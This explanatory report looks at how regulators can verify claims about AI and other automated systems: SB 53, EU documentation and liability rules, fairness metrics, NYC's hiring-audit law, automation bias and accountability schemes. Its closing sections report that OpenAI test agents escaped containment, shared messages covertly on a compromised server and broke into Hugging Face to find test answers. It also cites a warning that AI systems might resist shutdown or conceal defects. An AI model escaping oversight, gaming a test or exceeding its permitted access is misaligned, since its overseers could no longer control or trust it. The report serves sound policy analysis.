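A complex model makes this harder because its factors can interact. Suppose a model deducts 40 points only from applicants who have both a short credit history and a large balance. Correcting either one would restore all 40 points, so each seems responsible for the whole deduction. But adding just one to a file with neither would deduct nothing, so neither seems responsible. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, average each factor's effect over the possible orders of adding them, which attributes 20 points to each. All three answers are mathematically correct, so the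 examiner has to know which method the lender used and whether it suits the purpose.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they could not excuse vague reasons by saying a model was too complicated to explain. The bureau has since withdrawn many of its guidance documents, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute.

Lumbroso distinguishes between legible, contestable and verifiable reasons. A lender that tells a rejected applicant "Your balance is too high" has given a legible reason. "We would have approved you with a balance below $4,000" is also contestable, because it states what would have changed the decision. An examiner with access to the model can verify it by lowering the balance and running the application again. Regulation B does not require lenders to give such a figure, but a regulator that wanted to check the reasons produced by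 complex models could start by asking for one.

The examiner also has to know that the model being examined is the one that made the decision. Scaramuzza and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing anything else. A lender could prove that an approved model had produced a particular refusal while keeping the model secret. They think the full technique is best suited to audits on demand, since other methods need less computation to check large numbers of decisions. Such a proof would expose a lender that had swapped models, but it would not show that the lender's stated reasons were the real ones.

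### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires documents about the risk that a frontier model will contribute to a catastrophe. This risk is much less definite than a credit refusal, which is a single decision with a file that an examiner can open. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

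According to the text of the law in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a developer must:

- publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from using models internally, normally every three months;
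- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks or its compliance.

Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full versions for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law sets no standard for how safe a model or how good the framework should be.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He said that by covering only the largest models it could give the public "a false sense of security". He then commissioned the working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach of "trust but verify". The legislature's own analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and the text of *SB 1047* show how far the two differ:

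| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No prohibition beyond the developer's own framework |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Unredacted records | Attorney General could request them | Developer must keep them |
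| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation for a first offence | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first offence would have been at least about $10 million. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, and a smaller share for the larger ones.

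Legislators also weakened SB 53 itself before passing it. An earlier version had a maximum penalty of $10 million and would have made assessments of internal models public. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) preserves the wording of another provision that was cut. Each year from 2030, an independent auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially followed its own protocol and sent the Attorney General a summary, which would have given the state regular evidence about whether the documents were true.

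### How California can check what companies publish

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting California's SB 53 into practice. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy. But Ziosi and colleagues think California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

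Verification is weak at present. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) allows only the Attorney General to sue for the penalties. A false statement is also lawful if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

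*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. But it argues that the incentive to mislead is weak, because published documents form a written record that regulators can use if the claims later prove false. This is plausible for claims that events will eventually test, but less reassuring about a catastrophe, because regulators could use the record only after the harm.

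The first public dispute under the law showed that a written record can also be hard to interpret. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) explains that OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk "high", which the watchdog took to require special safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the model could not do so. The company admitted that its wording was ambiguous and that it relied on proxies for such independence, having no definitive test.

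Everyone in the dispute could read the framework and the report on the model, but they could not agree on whether OpenAI had complied. SB 53 allowed the watchdog to allege a violation of the law, rather than only complain that OpenAI had broken a promise.

Companies can also rewrite their safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks and compared each material change with the company's own account of what it had changed. Companies did not clearly identify 64% of the changes. The figure falls to 30% if a vague reference to the right group of commitments counts. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

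An AI model did much of Zhu's coding of the changes, and no second person coded them independently, so the exact figures are uncertain. The proposed remedy is still sensible. California requires companies to justify a material change within 30 days, but not to list each commitment they changed. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of one of its frameworks, so a rule requiring them from every company would take little work to follow and be easy to check.

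Incident reports are supposed to give the state information that the published documents omit. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Under that law, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deceiving the developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. LawAI thought it was far from clear whether the attack triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

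The Attorney General of California has since obtained more information by investigating. In November he sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company misled the public about its safeguards and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

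OpenAI said its effort to understand the problem had been extensive and transparent, and included detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. But if the numbers are right, the company could have described the 27 incidents accurately and still left out about two-thirds of the total. Even an expert could not have discovered the omission from the 27 descriptions alone.

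### The EU's documentation duties

The EU gives its regulator stronger powers to check. The AI Office can request technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models. This must cover the model's design, training data, computation and energy use, among other things. Providers must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the requirements to document the model and inform those companies, unless they pose systemic risks. Under a voluntary code of practice, signatories whose models pose such risks also keep a safety framework and, as Zhu notes, send the AI Office each update.

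The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. Because the AI Office can run its own evaluations, it doesn't have to accept a developer's reported test scores.

Other entries are harder to verify. An official can easily see whether a provider has published a summary of its training content. But to find out whether the summary omits a large collection of pirated books, the official would need access to the data or to records of how the provider gathered it, and enough expert staff to search them.

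### What transparency scores measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about subjects such as training data and the computation they used. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

The fall may overstate the change in companies' behaviour, because the 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Differences within the same year are more informative. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, and scored about five times as many points on matters such as data and computation. Business customers can perhaps insist on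 documentation in a way that individual users can't.

A high score shows that a company has disclosed a lot, but a company that invented its figures could score as well as an honest one. To check whether claims are true, an assessor has to trace them back to the original evidence, such as test logs. Suppose a developer's report contains 200 factual claims, ten of them false. An assessor who traces 30 random claims has about an 81% chance of finding at least one false one. If only one claim is false, the chance is 15%. The assessor should therefore always trace the few claims on which permission depends, and sample the rest.

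Tracing claims can't reveal incidents that the developer left out of the report. To find those, the assessor has to choose some incidents from the developer's internal records, without the developer's help, and check whether they appear in what it published.

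## Fairness and human oversight

Even with all of a company's records, an assessor can't judge whether its hiring software is fair until someone decides which numbers to compare. Similarly, a regulator can count how many of a system's mistakes a human reviewer catches, but can't judge whether that oversight is adequate until someone decides how many missed mistakes are too many.

### Two measures of fairness that conflict

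Most people would want a program that flags people it predicts will reoffend to have both equal error rates and equal predictive value across groups. Error rates are equal if, in every group, the program misses the same share of people who reoffend and wrongly flags the same share of those who don't. Predictive value is equal if a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 true cases in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups, the program catches 80% of the true cases, and 80% of its flags are correct.

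| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases that the program flags | 40 | 16 |
| False alarms | 10 | 4 |
| People who are not true cases | 50 | 80 |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

A person in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag as a similar person in group B. No programmer need have intended this, because it follows from an identity that holds for any program of this kind:

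false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of true cases in the group, v is the share of flags that are correct (the predictive value), and c is the share of true cases caught. If v and c are the same for both groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ unless every flag is correct. Alexandra Chouldechova used this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) to prove that an imperfect program can't have both equal error rates and equal predictive value when true cases are more common in one group. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that equal catch rates and equal predictive value can coexist, but only with unequal false alarm rates. If the program in the example also had a 20% false alarm rate in group B, while catching the same 16 cases, half of its flags in that group would be wrong.

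The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. The program's developer replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both sides had chosen reasonable measures, and better data would not have resolved their disagreement.

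The most important fairness measure depends partly on what happens to the people who are flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal rates of missed cases across groups for a screening test that triggers a second look, and equal false alarm rates for detention, where a false alarm means locking up someone who would not have offended. In its example, 50% of one group and 30% of another are true cases. With the same threshold for both groups, the program has a false alarm rate of 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second, and it misses 28.2% of true cases in the first and 52.6% in the second. The first group therefore has the stronger complaint if a flag leads to jail, and the second does if it leads to medical treatment.

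Philosophers disagree about how to measure fairness even in detention decisions. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false alarm rates, and notes that reoffending rates differ far more between men and women than between races. Anyone who wants courts to equalise false alarm rates by race therefore has to say whether courts should also equalise them by sex, which could mean detaining more low-risk women or releasing more high-risk men. The recorded reoffending rates may also be wrong, because police records count only the people the police caught.

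A regulator can calculate all these measures if it has the data. Choosing between them means deciding who should bear the harm from the program's mistakes, and a legislature is better placed to do that than a statistician. If nobody chooses, developers can report whichever measure their product does best on.

### The four-fifths rule

Employers rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed, so nobody can calculate full error rates for most hiring software. American agencies have long used a simpler comparison. Under guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally see evidence of "adverse impact" when the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100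 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the employer just meets the rule.

The rule is easy to check, but it measures very little. A program that picked applicants by lottery would usually pass if enough people applied. With few applicants, one person can decide the result. If five of ten men advance, the employer passes with four women out of ten and fails with three. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, it could advance 5,000 men and only 4,100 women and still pass, although chance could hardly explain the gap. The guidelines let agencies consider sample size and statistical significance, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

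An employer that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. Under the Civil Rights Act, a challenger must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The challenger can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

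The federal government now rejects the idea behind the guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that if employers can be liable for unequal results alone, they will make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The office would use unequal results only to detect probable intent to discriminate, and would presume that aptitude tests are job-related.

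Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She warns that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. The employer in such a case may not have intended to discriminate, so a rule based on intent would probably miss much of the harm she describes.

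According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the DOJ opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act or end claims by individuals or under state law. But Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, and the federal agenda projected that the change would take effect in January 2027. The opinion does not change a hiring program's ratio of 0.7, and measuring the ratio again would not settle officials' disagreement about whether it is evidence of a wrong.

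### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has tried to make employers publish these ratios. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audit must report selection rates and ratios by race and sex. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating this law.

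Few employers have published audit reports or notices. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

Nobody can tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that description. An employer with no audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have concluded that its tool isn't covered because its recruiters have the final say.

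The published audits are also weak evidence. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 of them and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53%, though ratios for small groups can be erratic. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose an audit reports that 50% of men and 45 of 100 women advanced, a ratio of 0.9. If another 30 rejected applicants, all women, had not stated their sex, the women's actual rate would be 45/130, or about 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. In the worst case of this kind, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate might have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

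The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or no data about its own applicants. When data are scarce, auditors can use "test data". Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function instead of the tool, so their audits contain no information about how the tool scores people.

The city did little to find these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. The department relied on complaints,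 but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department as more aggressive in general under its current commissioner.

New York could fix much of this without deciding what counts as fair. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file audits with the agency, which would publish them in one place. The city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool. An employer that used one without publishing an audit could then hide this only by making a false declaration. Setting a pass mark would require deciding what counts as fair, and auditors cannot do that for the city council, which left a pass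 mark out of the law.

### Article 14 and the overseer who notices mistakes

The EU AI Act relies heavily on people to catch what audits and tests miss. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

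Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises this recognition of human fallibility as vague, and finds it surprising that the Act names no other psychological bias. Awareness is also a weak requirement, because an overseer could read the provider's warning in the manual, remember it and still approve a wrong answer.

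*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two ways overseers can fail. In a commission error, they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an omission error, they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment on commission errors, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten ratings were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

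| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group misread more than half the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These rates may be different in hospitals. A real product would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and radiologists might then trust it more and check its suggestions less.

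The radiologists also gave a wrong rating to nearly a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right. Human review can therefore spoil good answers as well as rescue bad ones. If an AI system is right in a share q of cases, review by the very experienced group raises overall accuracy only if

0.455 × (1 − q) > 0.177 × q, so q < 0.72.

With a system that is right 90% of the time, those radiologists would correct about 46 mistakes in 1,000 cases and introduce about 159. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, which a hospital would not do. It might accept many small disagreements about the rating in exchange for catching one cancer that the software had missed. But the calculation shows that adding a competent person doesn't necessarily make a system more accurate.

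Other studies found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice made them significantly worse than no advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access evidently ignored or missed much of what it got right.

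Some of these problems may shrink with training. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced radiology residents were much less prone to automation bias. The study had only 20 residents, who read case descriptions instead of images. Explanations of the system's decisions are a less dependable remedy, since they can make people accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

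Automation bias also makes agreement between people and machines hard to interpret. Doctors in Utah's pilot agreed with 91% of the chatbot's recommendations to renew a prescription. If they saw the recommendation before making up their own minds, some of that agreement may be deference. The state could find out by having some doctors decide before seeing the chatbot's recommendation.

### Testing overseers with usability trials

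Regulators of medical devices already have a way to test whether people can do what a design requires of them. For devices that could cause serious harm if misused, the FDA expects the maker to run a usability trial. The maker first identifies the critical tasks, such as setting the dose on an infusion pump. It then recruits at least 15 representative users from each group, such as nurses and patients at home. They use the device in realistic conditions, without help, while observers record mistakes and near misses. Afterwards the maker asks the users what went wrong, looks for causes in the design, and if necessary changes the design and tests it again.

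A trial with 15 users will usually find common problems but miss rare ones. If a confusing screen causes one user in ten to make a mistake, there is about a 79% chance that at least one person in the trial will make it. If it affects one user in 100, the chance is only 14%. But even a small trial lets a developer observe how people use the system instead of assuming it. Boeing needed that kind of check on its assumptions about how pilots would react to a fault in the 737 MAX.

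For a high-risk AI system, noticing and correcting a wrong output is a critical task. A regulator could require a trial in which ordinary overseers, with their usual workload and time limits, review real outputs that include some known mistakes. The results should include the share of mistakes they catch, the share of correct outputs they reverse, and how well the system performs without them.

The known mistakes should also be about as rare as in real use, because people tend to become less vigilant when there is seldom anything to find. If a system errs once in 200 cases, an overseer has to review about 2,000 cases to see ten mistakes. It may take less work to continue the test in service, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether the staff notice. This would also test overseers under real working conditions, which trials before sale may not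 reflect. A provider can test its system with well-rested staff, but a deployer may later give one tired clerk 400 cases a day.

From trials like these, a regulator could learn that overseers catch, say, 60% of a system's mistakes. Elected lawmakers should decide whether that is enough, given how much harm the other 40% would do and how much risk the public will accept. They also have to decide what to do if a trial shows that human review makes decisions less accurate. Most patients would probably want their scans read in whichever way is more accurate. In asylum and sentencing cases, though, many people would want a human to hear the case and decide it, even if a machine made fewer mistakes.

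## Accountability: who answers when a system causes harm

If a tired clerk follows an AI system's wrong advice to refuse someone asylum, the clerk may be blamed, even though someone else chose the software and set the workload. Accountability concerns who must answer for such a mistake and to whom. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, regulator or parliamentary committee. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

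A licensing board can hold a doctor who keeps renewing dangerous prescriptions accountable by questioning the doctor and taking away the licence. Utah's prescription chatbot has no licence, so when the state's licensing board wanted the pilot stopped, it sent a letter recommending suspension.

People often say "accountability" when they mean responsibility, liability or transparency. Responsibility is a duty to take care of something, or the blame a person deserves for neglecting it. An engineer can be responsible for a fault that nobody ever asks about. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and a company can often meet it by settling privately, without explaining what happened. Transparency means making information available, even if no reader has the power to question or penalise the company.

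### Trusting a system through the people who answer for it

Few airline passengers could judge whether an aircraft's software is sound, but they can know that the manufacturer understands it far better than they do and that a crash would cost the manufacturer a great deal. This gives the manufacturer a reason to look for faults, and the law gives victims a claim if it fails to find them. Accountability can therefore help users trust a system they don't understand, much as Knowles and Richards expect institutions to support public trust in AI.

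The threat of a penalty makes a company more careful only under certain conditions. Somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the system, which is difficult when software misses a tumour that the radiologist also misses. Whoever judges the case must be able to get the evidence, and the penalty must outweigh what the company gains by being careless. The company must also be able to reduce the risk. If a developer can't predict how its model will behave, the threat of a lawsuit won't improve its predictions, though it may persuade the developer to use the model only where mistakes do little damage.

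*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that accountability is also limited because an AI agent has nothing at stake when it acts. A human operator who thinks of hiding a failed safety check knows that it could end their career, and this influences the decision. An AI agent has no career to lose, and although its owners can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, that is an engineering repair. The paper considers giving AI systems a stake in their own future, but warns that such a system might resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

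Holding manufacturers liable has arguably worked well enough for autopilots, which have no careers to lose either. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but argues that liability affects what an agent does only if it leads the company to set up controls before the agent acts. For example, the company can limit which tools the agent may use and have a separate process approve and audit its actions. A regulator can inspect controls like these without understanding how the agent reasons.

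### Harm too large for the developer to pay for

The threat of having to pay for harm is a weak deterrent when a company could cause far more damage than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of that disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The precaution would save society an average of $500 million a year. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution would save it only $5 million a year. A developer that considered only its own losses would refuse to spend $6 million a year on the precaution. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem".

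Governments have dealt with a version of this accountability problem in nuclear power since the 1950s. Under the international conventions on nuclear liability, a plant's operator must pay for the damage from an accident even if the operator was not careless. Only the operator is liable, so victims need not work out whether a supplier was at fault. The operator must also hold insurance or other financial cover, and most countries cap its liability.

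A regulator can check an operator's liability cover in advance, but the cover may be far too small. Japanese law required TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, to hold cover of ¥120 billion. In 2023 the government estimated the total cost of the accident, including compensation and clean-up, at ¥23.4 trillion, nearly 200 times that amount. Japan does not cap an operator's liability, so TEPCO owed the victims full compensation. The reactors' suppliers owed them nothing. TEPCO could pay only with the state's help, and the state took control of the company in 2012.

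American nuclear operators share the cost of an accident. Each site carries $500 million of insurance, and after a serious accident anywhere in the country, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. The total is roughly $16 billion, about a tenth of Fukushima's estimated cost. This also gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. A similar pool might work for frontier AI models, because the few companies that develop them are well placed to judge one another's precautions.

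Making the developer exclusively liable would be less suitable for AI. A hospital that connects a chatbot to its prescribing system may be better able to prevent harm than the company that trained the model, and an exclusive rule would remove the hospital's reason to be careful. If a catastrophe would cause more damage than any fund could cover, money can neither fully compensate the victims nor deter the developer in proportion to the damage, so a regulator has to rely mainly on refusing permission to prevent it.

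### What a regulator can check before any harm

A regulator can check in advance whether a company would be able to answer for harm. Whether it actually would is harder to tell.

| Arrangement | What a regulator can check in advance | What shows only after harm |
|---|---|---|
| A named responsible body | That a company with real assets has accepted the duty in writing | Whether it accepts the blame or disputes it |
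| Funds or insurance | The amount, and what the policy excludes | Whether the insurer pays, and whether the money is enough |
| Logs | Whether an inspector can reconstruct a randomly chosen day's events from them | Whether the records of the accident are complete |
| Incident reporting | How quickly staff report a fault that the regulator has planted | Whether they report a real one that embarrasses the company |
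| Power to stop the system | How long a shutdown takes in an unannounced drill | Whether anyone uses the power when stopping is expensive |

Some of these checks are easier to pass dishonestly than others. A large corporate group could name a subsidiary with almost no money as the responsible body, so a regulator should also check the named body's assets. An unannounced shutdown drill is much harder to fake, because the regulator can see whether the system stops.

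### The authorised self-driving entity

Britain has built several of these checks into its law on driverless cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every vehicle the government authorises to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity". This company, which will often be the manufacturer or the software developer, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The government must first be satisfied that the company is of good repute, has good financial standing and can meet its obligations.

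Suppose an authorised car runs a red light while driving itself and injures a pedestrian. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drove, but can still be prosecuted for other offences, such as leaving the car uninsured. The pedestrian claims from the car's insurer, under an earlier Act of 2018, without having to prove the software was faulty. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The regulator can order the self-driving entity to correct the problem, fine it, or suspend the authorisation.

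The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold relevant information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. If a company withheld crash footage, as California accused Cruise of doing, both the company and the managers involved could face prosecution. This discourages companies from hiding failures, although prosecutors would still have to discover that information was missing.

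Nobody yet knows how well the scheme works. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have all of it in force in the second half of 2027. The scheme also suits cars better than some AI models. A self-driving company can update or ground its fleet, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't stop the copies other people have downloaded, even if the law names it as the responsible body.

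### Personal responsibility in British banks

A company can treat fines as a business expense, especially if the managers who took the risk have left by the time it pays. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since March 2016, banks in the UK have had to give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators approve these managers before they start, and can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

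A failure at the bank TSB closely resembles the problems of AI. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurances that the system was ready without making sure that the bank checked them adequately. The regulator did not have to show that he understood every fault in the software, because he was responsible for the checking.

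The evidence that such rules change conduct is mixed. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, nearly all the firms surveyed said the rules had improved behaviour, but firms have an incentive to tell their regulator that. Regulators have fined very few senior managers, which could mean either that managers have become more careful or that cases are hard to prove.

Better evidence comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), in which Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new marriage laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less to lose, and their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. Bankers didn't time their weddings around bank regulation, so the comparison is fairly good evidence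 that personal liability restrains risk-taking. However, these bankers stood to lose family wealth, which is a much stronger threat than an £81,620 fine.

An AI regulator could require developers to name the manager who decides whether a risky test may start, continue or restart. That would cost little, and an investigator would know whom to question.

### The EU's new product liability rules

A new EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under rules from 1985, which do not clearly cover software. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

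Suppose a patient suffers an overdose because AI software recommended too much insulin. The patient could hardly prove what went wrong inside the model. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but it has less reason than usual to withhold records because it may lose the case by doing so.

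The directive also deals with products that change after sale. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

The new directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not an unfair refusal of a job or a loan. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people bring claims over AI that depend on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The new directive also does not require AI developers to carry insurance, so an injured person could win a claim against a company that cannot pay. Only individuals can claim, and only for products that someone has put on the market or into service. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it is a company and was attacked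 mainly by a model that OpenAI had never released.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and tried to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages. They used the server to reach the internet and as a message board to share discoveries. They broke into Hugging Face largely to look for answers to the test.

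Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, put together a timeline from the company's disclosures:

- 26 May: an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but did not shut anything down.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Researchers traced the activity to the message board, and staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
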